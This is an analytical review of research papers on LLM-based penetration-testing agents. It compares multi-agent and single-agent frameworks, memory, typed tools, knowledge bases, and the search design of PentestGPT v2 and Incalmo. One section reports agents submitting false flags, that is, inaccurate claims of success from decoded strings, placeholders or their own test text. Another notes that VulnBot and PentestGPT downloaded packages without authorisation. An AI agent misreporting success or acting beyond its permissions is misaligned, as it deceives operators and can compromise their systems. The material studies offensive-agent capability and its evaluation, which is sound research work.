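Peng and colleagues conclude that single agents outperform most multi-agent frameworks, and the overall scores support this. But the multi-agent frameworks differ so much that their average describes none of them well. The table below gives the share of successful runs and separates the three best multi-agent frameworks (CTFSOLVER, LuaN1ao and SickHackShark) from the other seven.

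| Group | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coding agents with a simple prompt | 86% | 64% | 13% |
| Three single-agent frameworks | 89% | 52% | 17% |
| Three best multi-agent frameworks | 83% | 76% | 29% |
| Seven other multi-agent frameworks | 59% | 29% | 2% |

Extra agents brought no visible advantage on easy challenges. The best teams did better than single agents on medium and hard challenges, but choosing those teams after seeing the results exaggerates their lead. The hard figures also come from only four challenges. The other seven teams did worse than the single agents at every difficulty level.

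Judging by the logs, poor coordination between agents may explain why dividing the work hurt so many of the frameworks. In H-Pentest, three planners advised the executor at the same time, and their advice sometimes conflicted. CHYing's planner usually offered two options, but the main agent took the one with the higher confidence rating and rarely explored the other. In sub-agent-autopt, the executor told the planner too little about why a task had failed, and the planner then assigned nearly the same task again. This framework averaged 801 tool calls on the hard challenge it solved.

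CTFSOLVER avoided most of these handovers. One agent explores the site and suggests several possible weaknesses, and separate agents pursue them in parallel, each for up to 30 rounds. Once one finds the flag, the framework can stop the others. Peng and colleagues describe this stage as closer to several single agents working in parallel than to a team. The stage also resembles repeating a run and keeping the best result, except that each attempt starts from a different suggestion. Some of CTFSOLVER's success may therefore come from making more attempts within what the experiment counts as one run.

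LuaN1ao's agents shared findings through two structured records, one for tasks and one for the evidence linking discoveries. CHYing's agents passed information in ordinary text, which lost details over many exchanges. CHYing also kept only the ten most recent messages when it shortened its history, so it repeated earlier attempts.

Peng and colleagues consider memory the main difference between strong and weak frameworks. They support this with a challenge that required the agent to combine a file upload with a second vulnerability. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent missed a key vulnerability. In 11 it found the vulnerabilities but didn't try to combine them, and in four it tried and failed. The five successful runs came from five different systems, each of which failed its other run.

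Two of those systems were LuaN1ao and SickHackShark, which keep explicit records of their findings. Both identified the need to combine the vulnerabilities even in their failed runs, which Peng and colleagues interpret as a sign of a stable ability. They attribute CTFSOLVER's success to coincidence. But the two plain coding agents also succeeded once each, so the case for explicit memory here depends on an interpretation of the logs rather than on the results.

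A stronger model made a larger difference. With Claude Opus 4.6 in place of DeepSeek-V3.2, three single-agent frameworks without such records solved this challenge consistently. Across all 22 challenges, the same change raised CTFSOLVER from 34 successful runs to 38 and XBow-Competition from 30 to 37, so CTFSOLVER's parallel team led by only one run. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, XBow-Competition led by 94 points to 84, partly because CTFSOLVER's limit on rounds stopped Gemini when it was close to solving hard challenges.

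### Components that never ran

A framework's description may not match how it ran in the tests. XBow-Competition has a sub-agent, but DeepSeek-V3.2 never called it. CyberStrike has a second agent that condenses the history, but no run was long enough to trigger it. Peng and colleagues therefore classed both as single-agent systems. XBow-Competition did use multiple agents with Opus 4.6, which called the sub-agent on a few harder challenges. It solved one of these, a cross-site scripting challenge, by handing the exploit to a sub-agent with a fresh context.

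CHYing's code defines a tool for storing successful findings but never gives any agent access to it. Tinyctfer's agent often wrote notes but read them in only two runs. In one, it read them at the very end to prepare a summary, and in the other, the notes led it back to an approach that didn't work. Crediting either framework with long-term memory in a comparison would be misleading, because the agents barely used it.

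### Tokens, calls and time

Single agents generally made fewer model calls, but they didn't use proportionally fewer tokens. Most of these agents send the accumulated history with every call, so later calls are much larger. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two consecutive calls of about 10,000 and 11,000 tokens early in a run, and two of 40,000 and 41,000 later.

The figures for successful runs with DeepSeek-V3.2 show how this works out in practice:

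| Framework | Difficulty | Calls per success | Tokens per success | Tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | Easy | 61 | 0.71 million | 11,600 |
| XBow-Competition | Easy | 29 | 0.68 million | 23,000 |
| CTFSOLVER | Medium | 111 | 1.54 million | 13,900 |
| XBow-Competition | Medium | 47 | 1.52 million | 32,600 |

The totals are almost the same. CTFSOLVER makes more than twice as many calls, but each of its agents carries only the history of its own line of attack. Using few tokens per call isn't always good, though. H-Pentest condensed its history whenever it passed 6,400 tokens, which kept calls small but discarded clues that the agent needed later. SickHackShark used too many tokens per call, partly because its tool descriptions alone took up about 7,000 tokens and could be resent each time.

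Some of the largest differences in running time were unrelated to how the agents reasoned. Successful runs on easy challenges averaged 67 minutes with newmapta and about five with Kimi CLI. Peng and colleagues attribute newmapta's slowness mainly to the software library it was built on.

All these costs cover only successful runs. In Bouchari and colleagues' experiment, most of the savings from a planner came from shortening failed runs. A framework whose failed runs last for hours could therefore look cheap in Peng and colleagues' figures.

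### Large and small tool sets

Peng and colleagues found that CyberStrike scored 55 points with 30 tools (23 successful runs) and 58 points with 115 tools (24 successful runs). Their experiment changed the number of tools but not their form, whereas Deng and colleagues changed the form by building typed tools for PentestGPT v2.

With the full set, specialised security tools made up 20% of the agent's calls on easy challenges, 34% on medium and 41% on hard ones. With the reduced set, their share stayed below 8% on easy and medium challenges, while the share of calls that ran Python scripts rose from 11% to 29% as the agent wrote its own substitutes for the missing tools.

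Peng and colleagues argue that these substitutes are less reliable than specialised tools and can't replace them on hard tasks. The evidence for this is limited. The reduced version solved no hard challenges in eight runs, but the full version solved only one. On medium challenges, where the reduced version relied heavily on Python, it succeeded nine times and the full version seven times.

The agent also didn't always use the right tool from the larger set. On a cross-site scripting challenge, it never called the tool made for that kind of vulnerability and spent most of its steps on general-purpose tools before failing.

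Results from other models are harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 used Python for 32% of its calls in XBow-Competition, where it scored 55, and for only 3% in CTFSOLVER, where it scored 74. Peng and colleagues see this as a sign that GPT-5.2 did better when the framework offered richer tools. But XBow-Competition ends a run whenever the model replies without calling a tool, and GPT-5.2 sometimes did so after about 20 of the 100 rounds allowed. That stopping rule could explain much of the lower score.

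On harder challenges, frameworks mostly made more tool calls of the same kinds. SickHackShark averaged 155 calls on the easy challenges it solved, 233 on medium and 506 on hard, but divided them among its tools in nearly the same proportions at each difficulty level.

Some runs failed because of how the framework handled its tools, even when the attack plan was sound. VulnBot tried to use a program that wasn't installed. An installation prompt appeared, but VulnBot couldn't detect or answer it, so the process hung. In a CTFSOLVER run, the output of one tool call was larger than the model's context window, and the session crashed. Condensing the history afterwards can't prevent this kind of crash, so a framework has to limit the output before it reaches the model.

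VulnBot and PentestGPT also downloaded outside software packages without authorisation. In a sealed test container, this mainly makes the experiment harder to reproduce. On an operator's own machine, an unreviewed package could introduce malicious code, and a score based on flags would not reveal it.

### When retrieved knowledge misled the agent

Many of the frameworks had knowledge bases, meaning collections of attack examples, guides or ready-made tests that the agent could consult. Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge base from six of them and ran each again on all 22 challenges:

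| Framework | Score with knowledge base | Score without | Successful runs with | Successful runs without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 | 34 | 32 |
| LuaN1ao | 83 | 90 | 30 | 32 |
| XBow-Competition | 77 | 71 | 30 | 28 |
| CyberStrike | 55 | 61 | 23 | 25 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 | 20 | 20 |
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 | 17 | 24 |

Four of the six scores rose, but only Cruiser's total changed by more than two successful runs. LuaN1ao's seven-point gain, for example, came from one more success on an easy challenge and one on a hard challenge. For the other five frameworks, the experiment gives no good evidence that the knowledge base helped or hurt overall.

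Cruiser's gain of seven successes is more convincing, and there is a possible explanation in the logs. Its knowledge base contained examples of passwords, and the agent relied on them so heavily that it couldn't get past simple login pages. Without the examples, it found the right usernames and passwords by testing for itself. However, the logs show completed searches of the knowledge base in only nine of Cruiser's runs. The searches would have to have caused nearly all nine to fail to account for the whole gain, so some of it was probably luck.

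Agents rarely consulted their knowledge bases. LuaN1ao did so in half its runs, but searches made up at most 1.8% of the tool calls in any of those runs. The text agents retrieved was often about the right subject but didn't fit the target. On one challenge that used login tokens, both CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition retrieved advice on attacking the tokens. The weakness was in the data submitted through a form, and XBow-Competition spent a long time on the tokens before it turned to the form.

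Incomplete advice led one agent to abandon a correct diagnosis. On a difficult cross-site scripting challenge, it correctly looked up that kind of attack, but the methods it retrieved didn't work, and it gradually concluded that the site must have some other vulnerability. On another challenge, XBow-Competition retrieved two relevant pieces of advice, tried the first without success and never returned to the second.

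CTFSOLVER used its knowledge base more directly. It ran ready-made vulnerability tests against every page it found, so the model didn't have to decide when to search or how to apply the result. One test matched a known vulnerability in the version of the Apache web server used in one challenge. CTFSOLVER solved that challenge in both runs with the knowledge base and in neither run without it. Across all 15 systems, 25 of 30 runs identified the vulnerability but only eight exploited it, so a working test was more useful here than knowing the vulnerability's name. This advantage depends on the knowledge base containing the right test, which is much less certain for an unfamiliar target.

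### False reports of success

With DeepSeek-V3.2, six of the 13 frameworks submitted at least one flag that was not real. CHYing did so on nine challenges, H-Pentest on six, Tinyctfer on five, SickHackShark on four, CyberStrike on three and sub-agent-autopt on one. Changing to a stronger model did not eliminate the problem. CTFSOLVER submitted at least one such flag with Opus 4.6, as did XBow-Competition with GPT-5.2, bringing the total to eight frameworks.

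Most false reports began with a string that resembled a flag. On one challenge, the home page contained an encoded phrase. Several agents decoded it, saw that it was in curly brackets and submitted it as the flag. CTFSOLVER with Opus 4.6 and XBow-Competition with GPT-5.2 both submitted false flags on this challenge.

SickHackShark made a more serious mistake on the challenge that combined two vulnerabilities. It had completed the difficult part of the attack and uploaded test text formatted like a flag. When the server displayed this text, the agent treated it as the real flag and stopped.

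In other cases the model hadn't claimed success. When sub-agent-autopt's model wrote the word "flag" followed by a placeholder in brackets, the framework's pattern-matching code treated the text as a result and ended the run. CHYing's monitoring code automatically submitted a similar placeholder. Developers can fix these errors by changing the code that recognises flags, whereas a better model might still write the same placeholder.

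### What an independent check would catch

Peng and colleagues compared every submission with the planted flag, so these false reports didn't inflate the scores. They still reduced the number of successes, because an agent stops searching once it has reported a flag. If a framework checked each submission during the run and told the agent when one was wrong, the agent could keep searching.

Such a check cannot rely on the agent's own account. Narisetty and Kore plant a random flag and search the raw output of every tool for it, rather than accepting a model's claim to have found a vulnerability. *PACEbench* (2025), a benchmark that uses real software vulnerabilities, requires the agent to retrieve a newly generated flag from a file or database and submit it. Either method would reject a decoded phrase, a placeholder or the agent's own test text.

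A matching flag doesn't prove that the agent carried out the intended attack. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four other benchmarks. They reconstructed each run step by step to find where the flag first appeared and whether the agent had exploited the target before then. Depending on the benchmark, only 62% to 87% of recovered flags followed a demonstrated exploit.

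Some of the remaining flags were obtained without cheating. In 127 cases, the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning instead of a tool's output. Human reviewers judged that the model had worked out 115 of these flags and recalled nine from training or earlier exposure. In many other cases, the flag was visible on the target without an attack.

Requiring a demonstrated exploit lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed their ranking. The method relies partly on language models to label the steps, but security researchers who judged a sample without seeing its verdicts agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine" verdicts and 86.7% of the "undemonstrated" ones. A simple keyword search could not distinguish genuine solves from undemonstrated ones, because the same command can be part of a real analysis in one run and reveal an exposed flag in another.

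This problem may be smaller on the XBOW set, where, according to Narisetty and Kore, the flag can't be reached without a complete exploit. Peng and colleagues also checked by hand that each run contained a full sequence of tool use. An ordinary penetration test has neither safeguard, since there is no planted flag and the target's responses may be misleading. *ATOBench* (2026) tested agents against deceptive responses in 225 matched pairs of runs and found that an agent's continued activity was not evidence that it had successfully verified its findings. A client who receives a vulnerability report therefore needs someone to reproduce the attack and confirm its effect on the system.

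## Separating the effects of tools, search and memory in PentestGPT v2

The 13 frameworks in *Hackers or Hallucinators?* differed in so many ways that we can't tell from their scores which component made one better than another. In the 2026 paper that introduced PentestGPT v2, Deng and colleagues started with a plain agent and added typed tools, a search method and an external memory one after another. They chose these three components after studying why older systems failed.

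### Two hundred failed runs

Deng and colleagues ran five systems on the XBOW set, the GOAD network and the 13 machines of the original PentestGPT benchmark. The systems were PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot and Cochise, which specialises in attacks on Active Directory. They took 40 failed runs from each system. Two of the researchers independently labelled the causes of failure and settled disagreements by discussion.

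| Cause of failure | Type | Share of 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool or wrong syntax | A | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | A | 16% |
| Forgetting earlier findings | B | 18% |
| Committing to one path too early | B | 16% |
| Exploring without ever attacking | B | 12% |
| Failing to link successful steps | B | 12% |

Of the failed runs, 42% were Type A failures, or capability gaps, in which the agent described the right attack but couldn't carry it out. The other 58% were Type B failures, or complexity barriers, in which the agent used its tools successfully but planned badly or lost track of information it had.

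The mix of failure types depended on task length. Capability gaps accounted for 68% of failures on XBOW's short challenges, while complexity barriers accounted for 79% on GOAD, where attacks need many more steps.

Deng and colleagues describe capability gaps as failures that better tooling resolves. When they gave the old PentestGPT the tool documentation it lacked, its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38%. This large improvement removed only about 15% of the failures, far fewer than the 68% classified as capability gaps. Documentation is only one part of tooling, so this doesn't refute the classification, but the labels can't be used to predict how many failures an engineer could fix. Estimates also vary with the definition. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) attributes about 19.7% of failures in published ablations to execution.

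The paper attributes all the complexity barriers to agents' inability to judge during a run how hard a path will be. An agent that can't tell whether a path needs three steps or 30 may stay on it too long or abandon it too soon. Adding difficulty estimates reportedly cut complexity failures from 58% to 27% and left capability gaps unchanged, but the paper gives this result in a single sentence without describing the experiment.

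### Typed tools

PentestGPT v2's tool layer is meant to prevent capability gaps. When the model fills in the fields of a typed tool, the scaffold checks each value against the required type and the tool's rules, so it can catch a malformed request before anything runs. The scaffold also lists each tool's preconditions. For example, a tool that collects information from inside a network might require a working login. The scaffold then converts the tool's output into a fixed structure so that the model doesn't have to find the important line in pages of text.

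The layer's ready-made combinations of tools, called "skills", switch to an alternative when the preferred tool fails. When the agent encounters an unfamiliar service, the scaffold adds relevant documentation from a knowledge base to the prompt. Deng and colleagues excluded walkthroughs and benchmark solutions from this knowledge base.

### The difficulty index

For each branch of an attack, PentestGPT v2 calculates a difficulty index from 0 to 1, where a higher number means a harder branch:

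Index = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

- H is the remaining distance. The model estimates how many more steps the branch needs, and the scaffold rescales the estimates so that the shortest active branch gets 0 and the longest gets 1.
- E is confidence in the evidence, averaged over the findings on the path. A working password or command access scores 1.0, a confirmed vulnerability with an available exploit 0.8, a software version that matches a known flaw 0.5, and a guess 0.3.
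- C is the share of the model's context window already in use.
- S is the branch's success rate with Laplace smoothing, which in its usual form adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. An untried branch therefore starts at 0.5, and two failures without a success give 0.25.

In a pilot study of 50 runs, the model's estimates were wrong by 4.2 steps on average, but they ranked branches fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.71). The scaffold therefore rescales H to use only the estimates' relative values. As a result, a branch can appear harder or easier because the estimate for another branch has changed.

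If the index is below 0.3, the agent tries to exploit the branch. If it is above 0.6, the agent gathers more information first. If it is between these values, the model receives the index, the four scores and the current state, and chooses what to do. The agent abandons a branch whose index stays above 0.8 after three attempts.

### One branch worked through

Suppose an agent has three active branches, which the model estimates will take 4, 18 and 24 more steps. The agent is working on the 18-step branch, so H is (18 − 4)/(24 − 4), or 0.7. The path contains four findings with an average confidence of 0.5, the context window is 30% full, and two attempts have failed. The index is 0.21 + 0.15 + 0.06 + 0.15 = 0.57, so the model chooses what to do.

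New evidence can change that decision. Each row below adds its evidence to the starting position, except the last, which follows from the row before it. C stays at 0.3 for simplicity.

| New evidence | H | E | S | Index | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.57 | Model chooses |
| A third attempt fails | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.58 | Model chooses |
| The estimate rises to 21 steps | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.62 | Gather information |
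| A password works and the estimate falls to 4 steps | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Model chooses |
| The password also gives command access | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.26 | Exploit |

One more failure barely changes the index. With everything else unchanged, this branch would need nine failures in total to pass 0.6. It would also pass if the model estimated the distance as only three steps longer, and the model's estimates are typically wrong by more than that. E averages the working password with weaker findings from earlier in the path, which reduces the password's effect. Much in this example therefore still depends on the model's judgement, through either its estimate of the distance or its choice in the middle range.

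The exact weights and thresholds seem to matter little. When Deng and colleagues varied them on 30 validation runs from other Hack The Box machines, the share of sub-tasks completed stayed between about 71% and 74%.

### Choosing and abandoning branches

The index works inside a search tree whose entries are observations, untested hypotheses and completed actions. Ordinary code updates this tree, so the model can't corrupt it while rewriting the plan. That could happen in the original PentestGPT, which used a text list.

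Each entry has a promise score between 0 and 1, which starts as the model's estimate of how likely the entry is to lead to a successful attack. After an action, the new score is 0.7 times the old score plus 0.3 times the result, which counts as 1.0 for success, 0.5 for partial success and 0.1 for failure. A promise of 0.6 therefore rises to 0.72 after a success and falls to 0.45 after a failure. The agent then picks the entry with the highest value of:

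Promise + √2 × √(ln N / n) − 0.5 × index

N is the number of actions so far, and n is the number spent on that branch. The middle term is standard in this kind of search and favours branches the agent has tried less often. After 20 actions, it equals 1.73 for a branch tried twice and 0.77 for one tried ten times. The difference, 0.96, is larger than any possible difference in the difficulty penalty, so much of the agent's tendency to switch branches early in a run may come from this standard term.

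Deng and colleagues tested the penalty separately on their validation runs. Without it, the agent completed 68.4% of sub-tasks and backtracked 12% of the time. With the chosen penalty of 0.5, it completed 73.8% and backtracked 34% of the time. Doubling the penalty to 1 raised backtracking to 51% but lowered completion to 69.8%. This test is the closest the paper comes to separating the effect of the index from that of the tree. However, the researchers chose 0.5 based on these same runs, so the results may overstate its benefit.

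When the agent breaks into a host, that host becomes the start of a new part of the tree. The agent can use any passwords it finds there to pursue hypotheses elsewhere, and a new password can reopen an abandoned branch.

On the 13 machines, the old version of PentestGPT explored 3.2 branches per machine and went 12.4 steps deep before changing direction, while PentestGPT v2 explored 7.8 branches and changed direction after 5.1 steps. On the machine Falafel, the old version obtained password hashes (scrambled forms of the passwords) and then failed 47 times to crack them. It never reconsidered the format of the hashes, which pointed to another way in. In PentestGPT v2, repeated failures raised the index and led the agent to look for other ways to log in. Its knowledge base then supplied the relevant flaw, and its memory kept the passwords needed later, so the success depended on all three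 components.

### Facts kept outside the context

The memory is a database of hosts, services, login details, open sessions and vulnerabilities. Each entry has a timestamp and a link to the place in the tree where the agent found it. Before each step, the scaffold builds a prompt from the actions that led to the current position, the state at that point, the stored facts about the target and short summaries of the other branches. The agent therefore still has a password from the first host when it reaches the fourth, even if the conversation in which it found the password no longer fits in the prompt.

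As the context window approaches 40% full, the scaffold starts to summarise less relevant material. Past 70%, it deletes older parts of the path but keeps the findings. The 40% limit comes from a test in which Deng and colleagues gave models 50 penetration-testing instructions and padded the prompts with real tool output. Accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the window was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, which are older than those in the main experiments, so the best limit for newer models may be higher.

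### What each component added

The ablation used GPT-5.2 in its extended reasoning mode. The base agent had a raw shell, chose each action in response to the last result and kept only recent history. Each later row adds one component to the row above:

| Version | XBOW | Machines fully compromised (of 13) | GOAD hosts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With typed tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
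| With difficulty index and tree search | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With external memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

On XBOW, tools brought the largest single gain, at 14 points, but search and memory together brought 17. Deng and colleagues conclude that tools dominate on short tasks, yet better planning and record-keeping solved many of these short challenges that better tools had not. The tool layer removed about 30% of the base agent's failures, again well below the 68% that the researchers had classed as capability gaps. This may be because GPT-5.2 makes fewer tool errors than the models behind the failed runs.

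Adding tools didn't help the base agent compromise any more hosts on GOAD, which suggests that faulty commands weren't its main problem. If they were, better tools should have helped most on long attacks. For example, if tools raised the chance of completing each step from 80% to 90%, the chance of completing two steps would rise from 64% to 81%, while the chance of completing eight would rise from 17% to 43%. An agent can usually retry a faulty command, but it can't use a password it has forgotten, and it can write correct commands without knowing which host to attack next.

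The GOAD scale is also coarse. An agent that had nearly compromised a third host would still score two. All the GOAD figures come from one network, so the gains from search and memory there total one host each.

### Why typed tools may have helped

The tool layer combined typed fields with more tools, parsed output, skills and documentation, so the 14-point gain on XBOW doesn't show that the typed format itself helped. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) isolated the interface more carefully by giving two models the same office tasks with typed tools, a shell or both. The models scored 22 to 25 percentage points higher with the shell alone than with typed tools alone on a simulated software company's tasks, and 5 to 7 points higher on professional analysis. Adding typed tools to the shell brought no detectable gain.

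*NetAgent* (2026) reports a similar result for a defensive agent, which detects web attacks in network traffic by writing programs that call a library of functions. When the agent had to call the same functions one at a time, its F1 score (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) fell by 26.57 points. These results suggest that the documentation, skills and parsed output account for much of PentestGPT v2's gain, although typed fields may help more in penetration testing than in office work because the tools often have unusual syntax and long outputs. Mak and colleagues still recommend a fixed catalogue of tools where security rules restrict what an agent may do.

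### Why the order of components matters

The published ablation of PentestGPT v2 covers four of the eight possible combinations of tools, search and memory. Memory raised the XBOW score by eight points when added to an agent that already had typed tools and tree search. It might have added more to the base agent, or almost nothing.

The components also depend on one another by design. The difficulty index scores evidence from parsed tool output, and the memory uses positions in the tree to decide which facts to put in the prompt. The ablation added the typed tools before the search, so if they make the search more accurate, that improvement is counted as the search's. The tools may therefore have been essential for reaching GOAD's third and fourth hosts, even though they appeared to contribute nothing. Removing them from the finished system would test this.

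*NetAgent* contains an extreme example of one component's value depending on another. Removing the system's knowledge of attacks lowered its score by 5.39 points with trained classifiers in place and by 68.94 points without them.

The effects of some components depend much less on each other. *APT-Agent* (2026) tested all four combinations of two modules, one that corrected failed exploit attempts and one that reduced redundant actions. The agent succeeded in 59 of 70 runs with both modules, 46 with only the correction module, 50 with only the other and 38 with neither. The correction module added eight successes without the other module and nine with it, while the other module added 12 without the correction module and 13 with it.

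*Shell or Nothing* (2025) reports an experiment that removed components from the finished agent TermiAgent. Replacing its selective memory with the complete record of the test hurt performance much more than removing its tool module. This fits the GOAD result. Because the experiment started from the finished agent, it also avoids crediting tools before the other components are in place.

### How much older designs added

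Newer models narrowed some of the differences between the older systems. The five systems scored between 27% and 39% on XBOW with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. Deng and colleagues measure the gap relative to the lowest score, so it falls from 44% to 22.5%. In percentage points, it shrank only from 12 to 9.

The paper reports the same pattern on the 13 machines, with the range narrowing from 4–6 machines compromised to 7–8. But this comparison leaves out Cochise, which compromised four machines with either model. With Cochise included, the gap between the highest and lowest counts widened from two machines to four.

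The base agent in the ablation provides stronger evidence that the older designs had lost their advantage. All the systems below used GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning:

| System | XBOW | Machines (of 13) | GOAD hosts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| PentestGPT | 53% | 8 | 1 |
| AutoPT | 50% | 7 | 1 |
| VulnBot | 56% | 9 | 2 |
| PentestAgent | 61% | 9 | 2 |
| PentestGPT v2 | 85% | 12 | 4 |

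A plain agent with a shell did about as well as four purpose-built systems. Deng and colleagues argue that those systems were designed around weaknesses that newer models have largely overcome, such as short context windows, poor knowledge of security tools and trouble following long instructions. Better models could also make PentestGPT v2's own components less useful. Deng and colleagues argue that planning and state management will remain difficult however good models become, but a comparison of models from one period can't establish that.

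The 24-point lead over PentestAgent also includes the effect of better tools, because the older systems kept their own. If the new tool layer also added 14 points to PentestAgent's score, it would explain more than half of the gap, but PentestAgent might gain less because it already used function calls. Dhakal and colleagues recommend testing a plain coding agent as a control. The base agent partly serves as one, but it is a weak control because it discarded old history.

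Deng and colleagues designed, tuned and tested PentestGPT v2 themselves but ran the competing systems with default settings. They acknowledge that the developers of those systems might have obtained better results with them. They have released their code, so other researchers can check the results.

PentestGPT v2's headline score of 91% on XBOW, achieved with Claude Opus 4.5, is a best-of-three result, and the mean was 89%. The caption of the main results table describes all its figures as means, but the text identifies the 91% as best-of-three. The ablation's 85% with GPT-5.2 is also best-of-three, and the mean was 83%. These differences are far too small to explain the lead over older systems, and where the paper gives both figures for those systems, the best-of-three score is also about two points above the mean. The small gap suggests that "best of three" means the best complete pass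 through the challenges, rather than the share solved at least once in three trials.

The extra planning didn't make short tasks expensive. The median XBOW challenge took 12 model calls, 23% fewer than the average older system used, and cost $0.18. A GOAD run took about three hours, cost $28.50 and used 234 calls, 18% more than the older systems used, for at least twice as many hosts.

### When the search gives up too soon

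PentestGPT v2 compromised every machine in its 13-machine benchmark except PlayerTwo, which runs a game service with its own undocumented protocol. The agent identified the service, began to probe it and abandoned the branch after three failures. The index had worked as intended, but it can't distinguish a hopeless path from a solvable problem that nobody has documented, because both produce repeated failures, weak evidence and a long estimated distance.

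Deng and colleagues attribute the rising index to the failures and the high estimate of remaining steps. Under the published formula, those alone can't push the index over 0.8. No finding scores below 0.3 for confidence, so even with the longest distance and a success rate of zero, the first, second and fourth terms add up to at most 0.71. The context window would also have to be more than 45% full, or more than 65% full with ordinary Laplace smoothing after three failures. An agent could therefore abandon a promising but unfamiliar problem partly because its prompt had become long.

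On the validation runs, allowing four attempts instead of three reduced wrongly abandoned branches from 2.8% to 1.9%, but increased wasted attempts from 4.1 to 5.8 and lowered overall completion from 73.8% to 73.2%. That trade-off might suit a tester looking for undocumented flaws. Alternatively, the agent could set aside the branches it would otherwise abandon for a person to review.

PentestGPT v2 with Claude Opus 4.1 also attempted new machines with no public solutions in a live Hack The Box competition. It completed all eight easy and medium machines, two of the three hard ones, and neither of the two rated "insane". This is good evidence that the system doesn't depend on memorised walkthroughs, but no other version of the agent competed, so the results can't show which component was responsible.

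### Five functions added to older agents

In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) tried to improve three existing multi-part agents by adding one function at a time. They used the public version of PentestGPT, rebuilt AutoAttacker and PenHeal from published descriptions, and ran all three on GPT-4. They tested the agents on tasks from 14 vulnerable machines and challenges, and scored them by the share of sub-tasks completed.

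The five functions were:

- Global context memory, which keeps earlier results available throughout the test.
- Inter-agent messaging, which passes findings between components in a structured form.
- Context-conditioned invocation, which blocks unnecessary or repeated tool use.
- Adaptive planning, which changes the order of goals or the route after a failure.
- Real-time monitoring, which watches for changes on the network and lets the agent react to them.

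| Agent | Baseline | Memory | Messaging | Tool control | Planning | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttacker | 25.9% | +12.3 | +15.6 | +14.1 | +27.1 | +5.0 |
| PentestGPT | 41.2% | +13.7 | +16.2 | +12.9 | +11.0 | +5.0 |
| PenHeal | 52.1% | +4.2 | +11.8 | +6.6 | +20.3 | +5.0 |

Monitoring addressed the task of intercepting traffic between two machines, which all the agents had failed completely. This task requires reacting to events as they happen, and an agent does that badly if it waits for one command to finish before choosing the next. PentestGPT v2 has no equivalent function.

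In all three rows, the baseline and the five gains add up to exactly 100%. Separate experiments would almost never produce this pattern, because it would require each failed sub-task to be fixable by exactly one function. The pattern would make sense if Huang and colleagues had assigned each failure to the function they expected to fix it, but they present the numbers as measured improvements. The sizes of the gains therefore deserve little weight until someone repeats the experiment.

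Taken at face value, the results partly agree with the PentestGPT v2 ablation. Planning brought the largest gain for AutoAttacker and PenHeal, just as tree search brought the largest gain on Deng and colleagues' 13 machines (two machines, compared with one each for tools and memory). Memory and messaging also helped all three agents, which fits the finding that agents fail when they lose earlier results. But planning helped PentestGPT less than any function except monitoring, perhaps because PentestGPT already kept a task tree.

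Huang and colleagues added each function to the original agent separately, so the order of additions didn't affect their results, but this design can't show how the functions work together. Deng and colleagues added components cumulatively, so only the gain from typed tools measures the effect of a single component on the base agent. The closest counterpart to typed tools in the earlier study is tool control, which brought gains of 7 to 14 points. Tool control worked by preventing needless actions, while PentestGPT v2's tool layer also gave the agent new capabilities.

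## Moving planning or command-writing out of the language model

PentestGPT v2 gives its language model better tools, a search method and a memory, but the model still helps choose each attack and fills in the tool requests. Two other research systems hand part of this work to conventional software. In Incalmo, the model plans and ordinary programs write the commands. In CheckMate, a symbolic planner uses explicit facts and rules to work out which steps are possible, and language models choose among them, carry them out and interpret the results.

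### How shell agents failed on larger networks

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, first tested existing systems on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 hosts. The best was a plain shell agent using a prompt they had written with a security expert. They ran it with three models, five times on each network. With Claude Sonnet 4, it copied data from one of the 48 databases on a network modeled on the one breached at Equifax in 2017. On one other network, it obtained some of the data with either Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. PentestGPT and two other LLM systems obtained no data.

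The researchers compared the shell agent's logs with their own solutions for the two networks where it had done best. Depending on the model and network, 47% to 90% of its steps were irrelevant to the attack. Of the relevant steps, 6% to 41% used incorrect commands. The agent's context also filled up with low-level detail. In one run on another network, 108 shell commands added 54,000 tokens to the context, and a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

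Singer and colleagues concluded that the models were working at too low a level. Human red teams, who imitate attackers to test an organisation's defences, think about goals, such as gaining access to a particular server, and rely on established tools for the details.

### Incalmo's tasks, programs and services

Incalmo's model can request five kinds of task. A conventional program carries out each one:

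| Task | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Scan | Runs standard scanners to find hosts, services and known weaknesses |
| Find information | Searches common directories on a host for passwords and important data |
| Move laterally | Finds a route to another host and uses a known weakness to gain access |
| Escalate privileges | Uses a known weakness to gain administrator rights |
| Exfiltrate data | Finds the shortest route out of the network and copies the data along it |

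The paper calls these programs "task agents", but in the main experiments they contain no language model. The planning model writes a short Python function that returns either a list of tasks or a query about the network. The function can contain a loop, so one reply can request a scan of every known subnetwork. Incalmo runs the tasks and returns the results or errors, and the model plans again.

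Three services support the model and the task programs:

- The environment state service is a database of findings, much like PentestGPT v2's memory. The task programs update it, and the model queries it when it needs a fact.
- The attack graph service combines known weaknesses with information about which hosts can reach each other, and lists possible routes to a target.
- The command-and-control service keeps a connection to every compromised host, so later steps don't have to repeat the break-in. The shell agent often did repeat it, which became less reliable with each additional host.

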